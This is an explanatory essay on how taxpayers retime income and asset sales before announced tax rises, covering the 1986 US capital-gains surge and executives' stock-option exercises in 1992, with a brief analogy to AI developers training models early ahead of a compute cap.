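# How people and firms act ahead of announced tax changes, and what that suggests about AI training before a compute cap

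## Why an announced tax change moves activity in time

Governments often announce a tax rise months before it applies, which gives the people and firms who will pay it time to act first. Investors can sell shares early, firms can bring bonuses forward, and shoppers can stock up. Economists who study taxation care about this early activity because it raises the figures just before the change and lowers them just after, which makes the tax's long-run effect harder to measure. These episodes also offer some evidence about what AI developers would do if a government announced a future limit on the computing power used to train a model.

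If a firm pays an employee a bonus of 100,000 in December, when the tax rate is 40 per cent, she keeps 60,000. If it pays in January, when the rate is 50 per cent, she keeps 50,000. Paying a few weeks early therefore saves 10,000 in tax. The firm loses a month's interest, about 400 at 5 per cent a year, but the employee has the use of most of that money for the month. The tax may also fall due a year earlier, and a year's interest on 40,000 is 2,000. These costs are still much smaller than the tax saved.

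The calculation changes for income that would otherwise arrive years later. Paying 40,000 in tax now to avoid paying 50,000 later makes sense only if the 40,000 would have earned less than 10,000 in interest by then. At 5 per cent a year, earning that much takes a little over four and a half years. These figures are invented, but they show why a rise of ten percentage points can lead people to bring income forward by several years when they can choose its date. When acting early takes labour or materials, the period over which it is worthwhile is much shorter, because there are also costs such as overtime, storage or a machine that stands idle until it is needed.

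### Dates, rates and responses

The *announcement date* is the day people learn, or come to expect, that a rule will change. The *effective date* is the day the new rule starts to apply. The effective date is written in the statute, but the announcement date can be hard to identify. For example, Bill Clinton won the US presidential election of November 1992 on a programme of higher top tax rates. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2009), a research survey, cites several studies that document a large shift of income out of 1993 and into 1992, before Congress had voted on the increase.

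A *pull-forward* is activity that people move from after the effective date to before it. British officials call it *forestalling*. The matching shortfall afterward is the *unwinding*. The employee's December bonus is a pull-forward, and the gap in her January pay is the unwinding. Her bonus is also a *paper shift*, because its recorded date changes while the work behind it stays the same. A factory that runs extra hours in December to deliver goods before a tax rise makes a *real shift*, because the work itself happens earlier.

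An *elasticity* measures how strongly an activity responds to a tax, and economists use two versions that are easy to confuse. The first divides the percentage change in the activity by the percentage change in the tax rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2019), a briefing for the US Congress, uses this version for *realizations*, meaning sales of assets that make a gain in value taxable. If realizations rise by 5 per cent when the tax rate falls by 10 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5 (strictly minus 0.5, but writers usually drop the sign). The second version, which Saez and colleagues use, divides the change in the activity by the percentage change in the share that the taxpayer keeps. When a rate goes from 40 to 50 per cent, the tax rate rises by 25 per cent, while the share kept drops from 60 to 50 per cent, a fall of about 17 per cent. If income falls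 by 5 per cent in response, the same behaviour gives an elasticity of 0.2 on the first version and 0.3 on the second.

A *transitory response* is how people react to a rate they know is temporarily low or high. A *permanent response* is the lasting change in activity under the new rate. An announced rise produces a transitory response because people know the old, lower rate will soon end. Saez and colleagues explain that transitory responses are normally larger because people can substitute one period for another, but only if they can adjust easily. Someone who has to retrain or build something may barely react to a rate that lasts a short time, yet react a good deal over ten years.

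Capital gains show why the short-run response to a tax change can be so much larger than the permanent one. Owners of shares hold unsold gains built up over many years, and they can sell a large part of them in a month, but not every year. Over the long run, people cannot realize more gains than their assets accrue. A study by the economist Jane Gravelle, reported in a Congressional Research Service briefing, used this limit to show that the permanent elasticity with respect to the tax rate can be no more than about 0.5 at a rate of 22 per cent. Estimates from before 1990 had ranged from 0.3 to almost 4, and the briefing attributes the high ones largely to researchers having measured changes in timing. The error matters for revenue because, on the briefing's arithmetic, a small tax rise brings in 70 per cent of the extra revenue expected if nobody reacted when the elasticity is 0.3, and loses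 money when it is above 1.

### Measuring what moved

Measuring a pull-forward requires a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the tax change. The usual method compares actual activity with that estimate month by month, then adds up the excess before the effective date and the shortfall after it. In the invented example below, a tax rise takes effect on 1 January, and activity would otherwise have been 100 units a month.

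| Month | Counterfactual | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| November | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| December | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| January | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| February | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| March | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| April | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The excess is 100 units. Dividing it by the normal monthly amount gives one *month of normal activity*, a measure that allows share sales to be compared with wind farms. The shortfall is also 100, so people would have done all of the early activity by the end of March anyway. If activity had settled at 95 from April onward, the missing 5 a month would be the permanent response, and a careful researcher would measure it separately from the unwinding. If the shortfall had been only 60, either the deadline caused some activity that would never otherwise have happened, or the unwinding was still going on when the data ended. In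 real cases, it is often unclear which of these happened.

Comparing annual totals before and after a tax change can double-count the activity that moved. Suppose people would normally earn 100 each year, but they move 10 forward into the last year of the old rate. The tax office records 110 and then 90. The two years differ by 20, though only 10 moved, because the shift added 10 to one year and took 10 from the next. Each year should instead be compared with the 100 that people would have earned without the shift.

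This mistake matters more when someone uses the figures to compute an elasticity. A fall from 110 to 90 is about 18 per cent, and if the share kept after tax fell from 60 to 50, the elasticity with respect to that share is about 1.1. The true permanent response in this example is zero. Saez and colleagues give a formula for how much of the expected revenue from a small rise in the top rate is lost through changed behaviour. For the top 1 per cent of American earners in 2006, an elasticity of 0.5 implies a loss of 43 per cent, and an elasticity of 1.1 implies a loss of about 95 per cent. A government that made this mistake would conclude that the tax rise would bring in almost no extra revenue, when all that had happened was that some bonuses were paid early.

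Something similar happened with the American tax rise of 1993. Saez and colleagues compared the incomes of the top 1 per cent with those of the next 9 per cent, whose rates had not changed. Using 1992 and 1993 gave an elasticity of about one. Using 1991 and 1994, which avoid most of the retiming, gave a negative elasticity, as if high earners had reported more income because the tax went up. That cannot be right either, because top incomes were pulling away from the rest in those years for other reasons. Using all the years from 1991 to 1997 gave about −0.4 if the two groups shared a common trend and about 1.3 if each had its own. A narrow window picks up the retiming, but widening it lets in more of the other changes in income. No choice of years avoids both problems, so any estimate of a pull-forward is only as reliable as its estimate of what would have happened without the tax change.

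The same problem arises with petrol on a smaller scale. Coglianese, Davis and colleagues (2017) showed in *Anticipation, Tax Avoidance, and the Price Elasticity of Gasoline Demand* that drivers fill up before a fuel-tax rise and hold off before a cut. Economists who had used tax changes to estimate how demand responds to price tended to get implausibly large answers, and the paper identifies this anticipation as an important part of the reason.

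Another approach estimates permanent and timing effects together. In *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s*, the University of Michigan economist Joel Slemrod (1996) used annual US data from 1954 to 1990 to relate the incomes of the top 0.5 per cent of taxpayers to the current tax rate, the change coming next year, and the change since last year. He interpreted the effect of the current rate as permanent and the effects of the changes as timing. He estimated that a rise of 8 percentage points in the top capital-gains rate would permanently lower this group's share of all capital gains by 9 or 10 percentage points. If people expected the rise, the share would first go up by about 6 points in the year before. The method rests on fewer than forty yearly observations. It also uses the change that actually followed as a stand-in for the change people expected, so it misses any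 response to an expected rise that never came.

### Slemrod's ranking

Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, draws a broader lesson from the two big American reforms of the 1980s, the tax cuts of 1981 and the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which lowered rates on ordinary income and removed many exemptions. He describes "a clear hierarchy of behavioral responses". The timing of transactions responds most, followed by financial and accounting arrangements, through which people relabel income or move it to another entity. Labour supply, saving and investment respond least.

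His examples of changes in timing include the sale of assets in 1986, when realized capital gains nearly doubled ahead of a higher rate in 1987. He also cites the exercise of stock options, foreign direct investment, marriages and births. Deaths also seem to shift slightly around changes in the estate tax, though he acknowledges that some of this may be a shift in the reported date of death.

The best evidence on accounting arrangements comes from small companies. The 1986 act cut the top individual rate from 50 to 28 per cent and the corporate rate from 46 to 34 per cent, which put the top individual rate below the corporate rate for the first time since the federal income tax began. Owners responded by electing "S-corporation" status, under which a company's profit appears on its owners' personal returns. Slemrod reports that S-corporations filed 22 per cent of all corporate tax returns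 in 1985 and 42 per cent in 1990. A large part of the considerable rise in the reported incomes of the rich was income that had previously appeared on corporate returns.

The weak response in real activity, at the bottom of the ranking, is harder to interpret. Slemrod (1992), in *Do Taxes Matter?*, suggests two possible explanations: people may be unwilling to change what they do, or the tax system may give them so many other ways to respond that they don't need to. If the second explanation is right, closing off the ways to respond on paper could make the real response larger. The real response may also be understated because most studies follow taxpayers for between one and five years, while Saez and colleagues warn that effects on careers or accumulated wealth may take decades to appear.

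Later work gives the ranking mixed support. In *Does Tax Policy Affect Executive Compensation?*, Frydman and Molloy (2009) followed the top executives of 101 large American companies from 1946 to 2005, a period that includes decades of much higher tax rates. They found that pay hardly responded to tax rates, and could rule out an elasticity of taxable pay above 0.2. They take this as support for Slemrod's view that taxes have little effect on real decisions. But pay packages are financial arrangements, which should respond to taxes if Slemrod's ranking is right. Between 1950 and 1975 one kind of stock option carried a large tax advantage and many firms adopted it, yet changes in tax rates had no significant effect on the value of the options firms granted. Frydman and Molloy suspect that firms were reluctant to treat executives of similar rank differently.

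So the ranking is best treated as a claim to test against other countries and other taxes. It is also unclear how to classify a response that changes both timing and real activity, such as a company finishing a wind farm in December instead of March. Slemrod's leading example, the sale of shares, needs little more than an instruction to a broker. We can only learn whether heavy physical work moves as readily before a deadline by looking at cases that involve such work.

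### A limit on AI training

An AI model's *training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A *compute cap* would be a legal limit on the training compute of any one model. *Grandfathering* means letting what existed before a rule's effective date continue under the old rule. With grandfathering, a developer could keep using and selling a model that it had trained above the limit before the cap took effect.

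If a government announced such a cap a year ahead, a developer planning a large training run for after the date would have a similar reason to act early as the employee, and possibly a stronger one. She could still take her bonus in January and pay more tax, but the developer could not lawfully train that model at all. The benefit of training early would depend largely on grandfathering. If existing models were exempt, the developer would have a model that rivals who waited might not be able to match. Otherwise, the model would be useful only until the cap applied. Moving a training run forward would also be harder than moving a bonus. A firm can easily change the date of a bonus, but a training run needs chips, electricity and data in place before it can start.

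## American investors sell before the capital-gains tax rise of 1987

The asset sales of 1986, Slemrod's leading example of retiming, followed a change in how the United States taxed *long-term gains*, the profits on assets that the owner had kept for at least six months. Until the end of 1986, an investor could exclude 60 per cent of such a gain from her taxable income. The top rate on ordinary income was 50 per cent, so she paid at most 50 per cent of the remaining 40, or 20 per cent of the whole gain. The Tax Reform Act abolished the exclusion and set a top rate of 28 per cent on gains for 1987. Most sellers had never paid the top rate, and their rates rose proportionally more. Lindsey (1987), in *Capital Gains Taxes Under the Tax Reform Act of 1986*, calculated that the average tax rate on an extra dollar of gain would rise from about 9 per cent to more than 20.

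The new rate applied to sales after 31 December 1986. The announcement is harder to date. Gephardt and Wessel (1987), a member of Congress and his tax adviser, write in *Tax Reform and Capital Gains* that the House of Representatives passed a tax reform bill in December 1985. The Senate Finance Committee then changed it radically, including by removing the exclusion for gains. By 10 June 1986 the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates revenue for Congress, was already estimating the cost of restoring a 20 per cent rate to the Senate bill. Congress passed the final act in September and President Reagan signed it on 22 October. Investors had ten weeks to sell at the old rate if they waited for his signature, and more than six months if they followed the Senate.

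### How much they realized

Total realized capital gains rose by 90 per cent, from $170.6 billion in 1985 to $324.4 billion in 1986, and then fell by 56 per cent to $144.2 billion in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Two other sources differ slightly from the Congressional Research Service's figures, but the overall picture is the same. *Capital Gains Taxation in the United States* (Auerbach, 1988) puts gains at $166.4 billion for 1985 and $324.8 billion for 1986. Auerbach follows a Congressional Budget Office definition that leaves out short-term gains, which would explain why his 1985 figure is lower than the Service's. His 1986 figure is slightly higher, probably because he had only the tax authority's advance data. A later Treasury table, *Long-Term Capital Gains and Taxes Paid on Long-Term Capital Gains, 1977-2002* (2004), puts long-term gains at $166.4 billion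 for 1985, $318.9 billion for 1986 and $140.4 billion for 1987, each about $4 billion to $6 billion below the Service's figure.

If capital gains would otherwise have stayed at their 1985 level, investors realized an extra $154 billion in 1986, or nearly eleven months' worth at the 1985 rate. In 1987 they realized $26 billion less than in 1985, about a sixth of the extra amount from 1986.

### What they sold, and when

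In *Tax Reform and Realizations of Capital Gains in 1986*, Burman, Clausing and O'Hare (1994) studied the surge using a panel of tax returns that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had compiled to track asset sales. The act had made the old 20 per cent rate temporary, and their model treats it that way. The response in the data was dramatic and broadly matched the model's predictions.

Their best-known finding is that gains in December 1986 were seven times those of December 1985. The Congressional Research Service repeats this figure without saying which assets it covers. It may cover only shares, because *How Sales of Capital Assets Were Affected by the Tax Reform Act*, an IRS paper by Longton, Sailer and Wilson on the same panel, mentions only stock sales when describing the research. Even if the figure covers all assets, December may not account for the whole surge. Gains averaged about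 $14 billion a month in 1985. If December 1985 was an average month, gains in December 1986 were roughly $100 billion. That is an increase of about $85 billion, a little over half of the year's rise. According to the IRS paper, the research also found that stock sales rose and fell during 1986 as Congress debated the tax, so some investors were acting before the act passed.

The panel began with 12,980 returns, mostly from people with high incomes, and the IRS staff describe their weights as preliminary. It gives the following sale proceeds, in billions of dollars, for some of the main kinds of asset:

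| Asset | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 174.3 | 331.7 | 291.5 |
| Mutual funds | 16.6 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| Partnerships and S-corporations | 19.2 | 45.2 | 28.8 |
| Rental property | 38.4 | 53.5 | 45.3 |
| Owners' main homes | 99.9 | 119.3 | 147.2 |
| Business property | 28.8 | 21.7 | 21.4 |

Home sales rose by 19 per cent in 1986, against 90 per cent for stocks. Most home sellers had little reason to hurry, because an owner who bought another home of at least equal value within two years could put off the tax indefinitely. Sales of business property, which takes longer to sell, fell by a quarter.

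Of the 7.6 million people who sold assets in 1986, 3.1 million had sold nothing in 1985, and they accounted for about 30 per cent of the gains. But a similar number sold in 1985 and not in 1986, so much of this turnover among sellers may be normal.

Total sale proceeds in the panel rose slightly, from $733 billion in 1986 to $748 billion in 1987, but gains fell from $308 billion to $174 billion, or from 42 to 23 per cent of the sale price. Losses roughly doubled. The stock market crash of 19 October 1987 must explain some of the fall in gains. Another likely reason is that many owners had already realized their old gains and held shares bought recently at high prices.

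### Trading in winners and losers

*Tax Induced Trading* (Bolster, Lindsey and Mitrusi, 1988) looked for the same behaviour in stock market data. In an ordinary December, an investor whose share has gone up has a reason to wait until January to sell, because she then pays the tax a year later. If the share has gone down, she has a reason to sell at once and use the loss against this year's tax. December trading is therefore usually light in shares that have gone up ("winners") and heavy in shares that have gone down ("losers"). If the tax rate is due to rise in January, the owner of a winner has a reason to sell in December instead.

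To measure this, they divided the number of each company's shares traded each month by its monthly average over the previous year, and did the same for the market as a whole. They used three years of data to estimate how each company's trading normally moved with the market's, and used that estimate to predict its trading over the next twelve months. *Abnormal volume* is actual trading minus the prediction, so a value of 0.10 means trading was 10 per cent above what they expected. They then sorted up to 1,578 companies into five groups by how much the share price had changed over the 23 months to the end of November.

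Trading in the biggest winners was 9 per cent below expectation in the Decembers of 1980 to 1985, but 2 per cent above it in December 1986. Trading in the next two groups of winners also rose relative to expectation, from about 1 per cent below and 1 per cent above to almost 10 per cent above in both cases. All three changes are statistically significant.

Trading in the biggest losers was 26 per cent above expectation, almost the same as in earlier years. Bolster and colleagues had predicted that investors would keep their losers until January, because a loss would save more tax at the higher 1987 rate. Their explanation for the result is plausible. An investor whose losses exceed her gains can deduct only $3,000 of the difference from her other income in a year and must carry the rest forward. Part of a loss from December 1986 would therefore have reduced her tax in 1987 or later anyway.

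The increase of about 12 percentage points in the trading of winners and the sevenfold increase in gains measure different things. Trading volume includes trades by pension funds and others who pay no capital-gains tax. It also counts a share bought in 1960 the same as one bought last month, though the older share may carry a far larger gain. The market data are therefore better evidence that the tax changed which shares people sold than of how much gain they realized.

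### When it pays to sell and buy back

An investor who wants to keep her shares can sell them in December and buy them back at once. She pays the old rate on her gain so far, and the new rate will apply only to later gains. But she pays the tax sooner, so she loses the return she would have earned on that money.

Bolster and colleagues set out the comparison as an inequality, and with equal returns it has a simple solution. Suppose that the investor paid 1 dollar for her shares, that they have since gained *g*, and that they will return *r* between now and the final sale. The old tax rate is *c0* and the new one is *c1*. If she keeps the shares, she pays the new rate on the whole gain at the end, and is left with

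1 + (1 − c1)(g + r + gr).

If she sells and buys back, she has 1 + (1 − c0)g to reinvest, and pays the new rate only on its growth. She is left with

[1 + (1 − c0)g] × [1 + (1 − c1)r].

Subtracting the first amount from the second gives

g × [(c1 − c0) − c0(1 − c1)r].

The term (c1 − c0) is the tax she saves on each dollar of old gain. The term after it is the return, net of tax, that she gives up by paying c0 early. Selling and buying back is better when the first is larger, which means when

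r < (c1 − c0) / (c0(1 − c1)).

The two rates are swapped in the denominator of this condition as printed in the working paper, but the version here follows from the paper's own inequality. With rates of 20 and 28 per cent, the limit is 0.08 divided by 0.144, or about 56 per cent. Shares growing at 7 per cent a year take about six and a half years to return that much.

The size of the old gain affects how much the manoeuvre saves, but not whether it pays. Suppose an investor owns shares that cost her $100,000, are now worth $200,000 and grow by 7 per cent a year. The table shows what she has after all taxes, in thousands of dollars, ignoring commissions.

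| Years until final sale | Keeps the shares | Sells and buys back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 189 | +7 |
| 5 | 230 | 232 | +2 |
| 10 | 311 | 305 | −6 |

Commissions shorten the period over which selling and buying back is worthwhile. Gravelle (1991), in *Limits to Capital Gains Feedback Effects*, cites a figure of 0.73 per cent of the sale price for individual investors in shares. Paying that on both the sale and the repurchase would use up about a third of the example investor's saving over a one-year horizon and all of it over five years. Selling real property cost at least 6 or 7 per cent, which is $12,000 or more on an asset of this value, so nobody would sell a building and buy it back to save $7,000 in tax. Owners also had a reason never to sell, because gains held until death were exempt from the tax.

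The calculation helps to explain why the shortfall in 1987 was so small. Someone who had planned to sell in 1990 could save tax by selling in December 1986 and buying back, which would reduce the gains realized in 1990 rather than 1987. If many investors did this, the shortfall would have been spread over several years. If some of them would otherwise have kept their shares until death, part of the surge would never have been offset by lower gains later. The Congressional Research Service thinks owners hold nearly all long-unrealized gains until death. The annual totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

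### What else raised sales in 1986

Share prices rose strongly in 1986, which would have raised gains even without a tax change. Auerbach allows for this by dividing each year's gains by the Standard and Poor's 500 index of share prices. This ratio rose 54 per cent, from 0.89 in 1985 to 1.37 in 1986, while gains themselves rose 95 per cent on his figures. If gains had only kept pace with the index, they would have reached about $211 billion, which leaves an excess of about $114 billion. Lindsey's forecast from household wealth was $153 billion, which implies an excess of about $166 billion in long-term gains. That forecast is probably too low, because people had realized more than $153 billion in 1985.

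Gains also probably do not move in proportion to share prices. If a share cost $60 and is worth $100, a 27 per cent rise in its price increases the gain by two-thirds, from $40 to $67. But in an equation that Auerbach estimated on data from 1954 to 1985, a 10 per cent rise in the real value of household shareholdings is associated with only about 5 per cent more gains. The excess could therefore be somewhat outside the range of $114 billion to $166 billion, but no reasonable adjustment for share prices eliminates it.

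The act gave some owners another reason to sell. Many people had bought rental property, or shares in partnerships, to deduct the losses from their other income. The act limited those deductions, and Longton and colleagues think this contributed to the sales of these assets. The limit can't account for much of the total increase in sale proceeds, because stocks made up more than 60 per cent of it.

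### Permanent and transitory responses

The top tax rate on long-term gains was the same in 1985 and 1986, yet realized gains almost doubled. An equation that relates gains only to the current year's rate can't explain that increase. Auerbach concluded that the expected change in rates, which most researchers had ignored, might matter more than their level. When he added the following year's rate to an equation estimated on earlier data, it predicted $265 billion of gains for 1986, far above the 1985 figure but still $60 billion too low. Once he included 1985 and 1986 in the data, the estimated effect of the permanent rate was close to zero.

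His estimates were too imprecise to rule out any of three possibilities, and he showed how much this mattered by simulating a cut in the tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent. If people didn't respond at all, revenue would fall by 40 per cent. If the whole measured response was permanent, revenue would fall by 17 per cent in the long run. If the response was mostly a change in timing, as his best estimates implied, revenue would fall by 38 per cent in the long run, and realizations would also drop by 28 per cent in the year before the cut while investors waited.

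Studies of individual taxpayers had a related problem. Feldstein, Slemrod and Yitzhaki compared investors in the single year 1973 and found an elasticity with respect to the tax rate of about 3.75. But a rich person's tax rate rises and falls with her income. A business owner who has a bad year drops into a lower bracket and may choose that year to sell her shares. Her low rate then coincides with large gains in the data, although she might sell no more over her lifetime if her rate were always low. Later studies tried to correct for this by averaging each person's rate over three years, but a spell of low income can last longer than that, so the average may still pick up timing. The surge of 1986 made the objection hard to dismiss, because it showed how much wealthy investors would change the timing of their sales when they had a reason to.

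The dispute had large consequences for the federal budget. In 1991 the government proposed to exempt up to 30 per cent of gains from tax. Gravelle reports that the proposal would have cost about $90 billion over 1991 to 1996 if nobody changed their behaviour. The Joint Committee on Taxation, using an elasticity of 0.76, expected it to cost $10.6 billion. The Treasury used 0.98 and expected the proposal to raise $9.5 billion.

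Burman and Randolph (1994), whose study the Congressional Research Service summarizes, separated the two responses better by using differences between state tax rates, which last for years and don't depend on whether a particular person has had a bad year. They estimated a permanent elasticity of 0.22 at a tax rate of 22 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a transitory elasticity above 6. Repeating the study with later data gave about 0.25 and 4.9. The post-1990 studies that the Congressional Research Service considers usable give permanent elasticities from 0.22 to 0.90, but the two highest estimates again come from using neighbouring years to work out a person's permanent rate.

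Gravelle's upper limit on the permanent elasticity avoids these statistical problems. She compared the gains that Americans realized between 1954 and 1989 with the gains that accrued on their assets. After excluding gains that the tax would not have reached, such as most gains on homes and on shares held by charities, she found that people had realized about 46 per cent of what accrued. Taxes and selling costs together took about 30 per cent of realized gains. Without them, realizations could at most have slightly more than doubled, from 46 to 100 per cent of accruals. She converted that maximum into an elasticity of 0.53 at a 22 per cent tax rate. She argued that the true value must be well below this, since many owners of family businesses or controlling stakes would not sell every year even if selling were free.

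The argument is strong against an elasticity of 3 or 4 but weaker against one of 0.7, because the conversion assumes that the same equation holds down to a tax rate of zero, where there is no experience to check it against. The argument also treats accruals as fixed, although a lower tax might lead people to buy more assets that produce gains. Gravelle also wrote the Congressional Research Service briefing, so its use of her limit to judge the other studies is not independent support.

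### Forecasts made before the figures arrived

Lindsey published his forecasts in April 1987, before he could know how much in gains investors had realized. He took estimates of how investors respond to tax rates from five earlier studies and used them with a large sample of tax returns to make thirteen forecasts. In some he assumed that investors react only to the current rate, and in others that they also react to past or future rates. Twelve forecasts showed the higher rate reducing revenue over five years, and the other showed almost no change.

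Two of the forward-looking versions predicted a very large surge. One put 1986 realizations at more than twice their normal level of $153 billion, and actual long-term gains were $319 billion. In a third forward-looking version, based on a Treasury study, early selling added only about $2 billion to revenue, compared with about $15 billion and $20 billion in the other two. The official forecasters also expected early selling, but less than occurred. The Treasury projected an extra $12.5 billion of revenue in fiscal year 1987, while the tax paid on 1986 gains was $25.7 billion more than the year before. The two periods don't match exactly, but the Treasury seems to have expected only about half of what happened.

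The forecasts for later years were less accurate. The next table compares the lowest and highest of his five main forecasts with the long-term gains in the Treasury table. All five forecasts treat the new rate as permanent and leave out any retiming. The last two columns compare the tax he expected under the old law with the tax people paid. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Lowest forecast of gains | Highest forecast | Actual gains | Tax expected under old law | Tax paid |
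|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 37.4 | 116.6 | 140.4 | 25.4 | 31.8 |
| 1988 | 37.6 | 122.7 | 153.3 | 27.7 | 36.7 |
| 1989 | 39.9 | 132.4 | 141.1 | 30.2 | 32.4 |
| 1990 | 43.1 | 142.7 | 115.7 | 32.8 | 25.9 |
| 1991 | 46.4 | 154.3 | 98.4 | 35.8 | 21.6 |

For three years, gains were higher than in all five forecasts. This is surprising because investors had moved sales forward into 1986, which should have pushed later gains below a forecast that ignored those early sales. The lowest forecast, which used the response that Feldstein, Slemrod and Yitzhaki had found, was too low by more than $100 billion in each of those years. Lindsey had warned that the tax rise was larger than any in the data behind these studies.

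By 1991 gains were well below the highest forecast. The top rate had hardly changed since 1987, so something else must have reduced them. The economy had gone into recession in 1990, whereas Lindsey had assumed that share and property values would grow by 8 per cent a year. Over the five years, people paid $148 billion in capital-gains tax, close to the $152 billion he had expected under the old law. Including the 1986 surge, they paid about $26 billion more than he had expected.

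The Joint Economic Committee of Congress later argued that the higher rate had held revenue down. It noted that revenue began to decline when the rate rose in 1987, and that the tax raised $36.4 billion in 1985 and $36.2 billion in 1994, adjusted for inflation. But revenue in 1987 fell from a peak that investors had created by selling early, and it was still higher than in 1985. Comparing 1985 with 1994 avoids that peak, but the result depends heavily on the years chosen, since revenue fell by 41 per cent between 1988 and 1991 while the top rate barely changed.

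## American executives and companies act before the tax rises of 1993 and 2013

The investors who sold shares in 1986 could read the new tax rates in a bill before Congress. In late 1992 and late 2012, Americans with high incomes had little more than an election result to guide them. Bill Clinton won in November 1992 after promising to raise their taxes. Congress enacted the increase in August 1993 and backdated it to 1 January, so anyone who waited for the law was too late to act. Twenty years later, Barack Obama's re-election on 6 November 2012 made another rise in top rates almost certain, but he did not sign it into law until 2 January 2013, after the last year of lower rates had ended.

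### Executives cash in stock options in 1992

The 1993 act raised the top rate on ordinary income from 31 to 39.6 per cent. In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, the economist Austan Goolsbee (2000) studied how executives responded. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where he worked, he collected pay data for more than 10,000 executives from 1991 to 1995. The data came from proxy statements, in which listed American companies must disclose the pay of their five top executives.

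These executives' average taxable income rose by $242,000, or 27 per cent, in 1992, then fell by $179,000, or almost 16 per cent, in 1993. Nearly all of the response came from stock options. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares in her company at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day she receives the option. She usually gains the right to use, or *exercise*, her options in stages over three to five years, and most options expire after ten (Hall and Liebman 2000, *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*). If the fixed price is $20 and the shares now trade at $50, she makes $30 on each share by exercising. For the most common kind of option, the government taxes that profit as ordinary income in the year she exercises the option.

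An executive can therefore choose which of several tax years the profit falls in. Exercising her options early is a paper shift, because she has already done the work the company gave her them for.

Michael Eisner, the chief executive of Disney, exercised options worth almost $200 million on 30 November 1992, less than four weeks after the election, and none in 1993. He would have owed about $17 million more in tax on the same profit if he had waited until January. Eisner alone accounted for more than 2 per cent of the 1993 fall in taxable income among the million Americans with the highest incomes. The executives in Goolsbee's sample made up 1 per cent of that million but accounted for about a fifth of the fall. Executives without stock options were six times less responsive to the tax change, and salaries and bonuses changed too little to matter.

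Goolsbee estimated that the short-run elasticity of executives' taxable income with respect to the share they keep after tax was above one. After a year, the elasticity was at most 0.4 and probably close to zero. If he is right, most of the income that seemed to disappear in 1993 had moved into 1992.

His regressions relate each executive's income to the share she keeps after tax this year and the share she will keep next year. The coefficient on next year's share is about −0.87, so if she expects to keep 1 per cent less next year, her income this year rises by about 0.87 per cent. At the top rate, the share kept fell from 69 to 60.4 cents in the dollar. The coefficient therefore implies a rise of about 12 per cent in 1992 incomes, or roughly six weeks' income.

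That is less than half of the 27 per cent rise in incomes in 1992. Average income in 1993 was also $63,000 above its 1991 level. If executives had only moved income from 1993 into 1992, it should have been below that level. In Goolsbee's regressions, an upward trend in pay accounts for most of the remaining growth.

### Rising share prices

Hall and Liebman thought the stock market explained much of the surge better than the tax did. Higher share prices make options more profitable. They also tie more of an executive's wealth to one company, which gives her a reason to cash in some options. A steady trend cannot capture this, because share prices do not rise steadily. In 1991, shares in the companies that Hall and Liebman studied returned 46.6 per cent on average.

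The table shows their averages for the chief executives of 272 companies, in thousands of 1994 dollars. The last column is the return on the companies' shares in the year before.

| Year | Salary and bonus | Option gains | Options held at start of year | Gains as share of options held | Share return in previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1,028 | 618 | 2,880 | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| 1991 | 1,020 | 547 | 2,688 | 20.3% | −0.1% |
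| 1992 | 1,070 | 1,250 | 4,552 | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| 1993 | 1,209 | 743 | 4,299 | 17.3% | 20.6% |
| 1994 | 1,262 | 378 | 5,113 | 7.4% | 15.4% |

Chief executives began 1992 with options worth 69 per cent more than a year earlier. If they had cashed in the same proportion as in 1991, their gains would have risen from $547,000 to about $926,000, but they rose to $1.25 million. On this rough calculation, larger holdings explain a little over half of the increase, which leaves about $324,000 to be explained by the tax and anything else that made executives more willing to exercise. The proportion cashed in then fell sharply, as expected if executives had exercised early. But the same calculation gives a shortfall of nearly $800,000 over 1993 and 1994, more than twice the 1992 excess, so early exercise cannot be the only reason for the fall.

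Hall and Liebman also looked for changes in timing around the reforms of 1981 and 1986, which cut the top rate on ordinary income. Executives who expected a cut had a reason to wait, but Hall and Liebman found no pattern of delay around either reform. Option gains around the second reform peaked in 1987, when the top rate was 38.5 per cent, although executives knew it would fall to 28 per cent in 1988.

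The 1980s are a weaker test than they first appear. Hall and Liebman acknowledge that waiting may be harder than acting early, since an executive cannot postpone an option that is about to expire. Options were also a much smaller part of pay in the early 1980s. Some executives had no reason to wait in 1981, because a separate ceiling on the tax on earned income already held their rate down. Average option gains rose by about 70 per cent between 1986 and 1987, when the top rate fell from 50 to 38.5 per cent, as they would if executives had waited for the cut. It is unclear why they did not wait one more year.

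Their most direct challenge to Goolsbee was to repeat his regression on their own data. At first, they found much the same result for 1992, with a coefficient of −1.2 on next year's share. They then added each company's stock return in the current and previous year, and the value of its chief executive's options. The coefficient shrank to −0.13, which would mean that executives brought forward about one week's income instead of six.

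However, one of Goolsbee's regressions does include each company's market value, and the coefficient in that regression is still −0.76. So the two sides disagree partly about which measure of share prices to use. The recent rise in a company's shares and the options an executive has yet to exercise probably matter more to her than the company's current value, which favours Hall and Liebman's version.

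Their estimate is imprecise, though, with a standard error of 0.34 and a 95 per cent range from about −0.8 to +0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no retiming, but it also just includes Goolsbee's −0.76. A larger sample might not settle the matter, because top executives faced the same tax rise just after the same stock market boom. Hall and Liebman accept Goolsbee's warning that total incomes in 1992 and 1993 cannot show a large lasting response to tax. They still disagree with him about how much of the surge would have happened without the tax rise.

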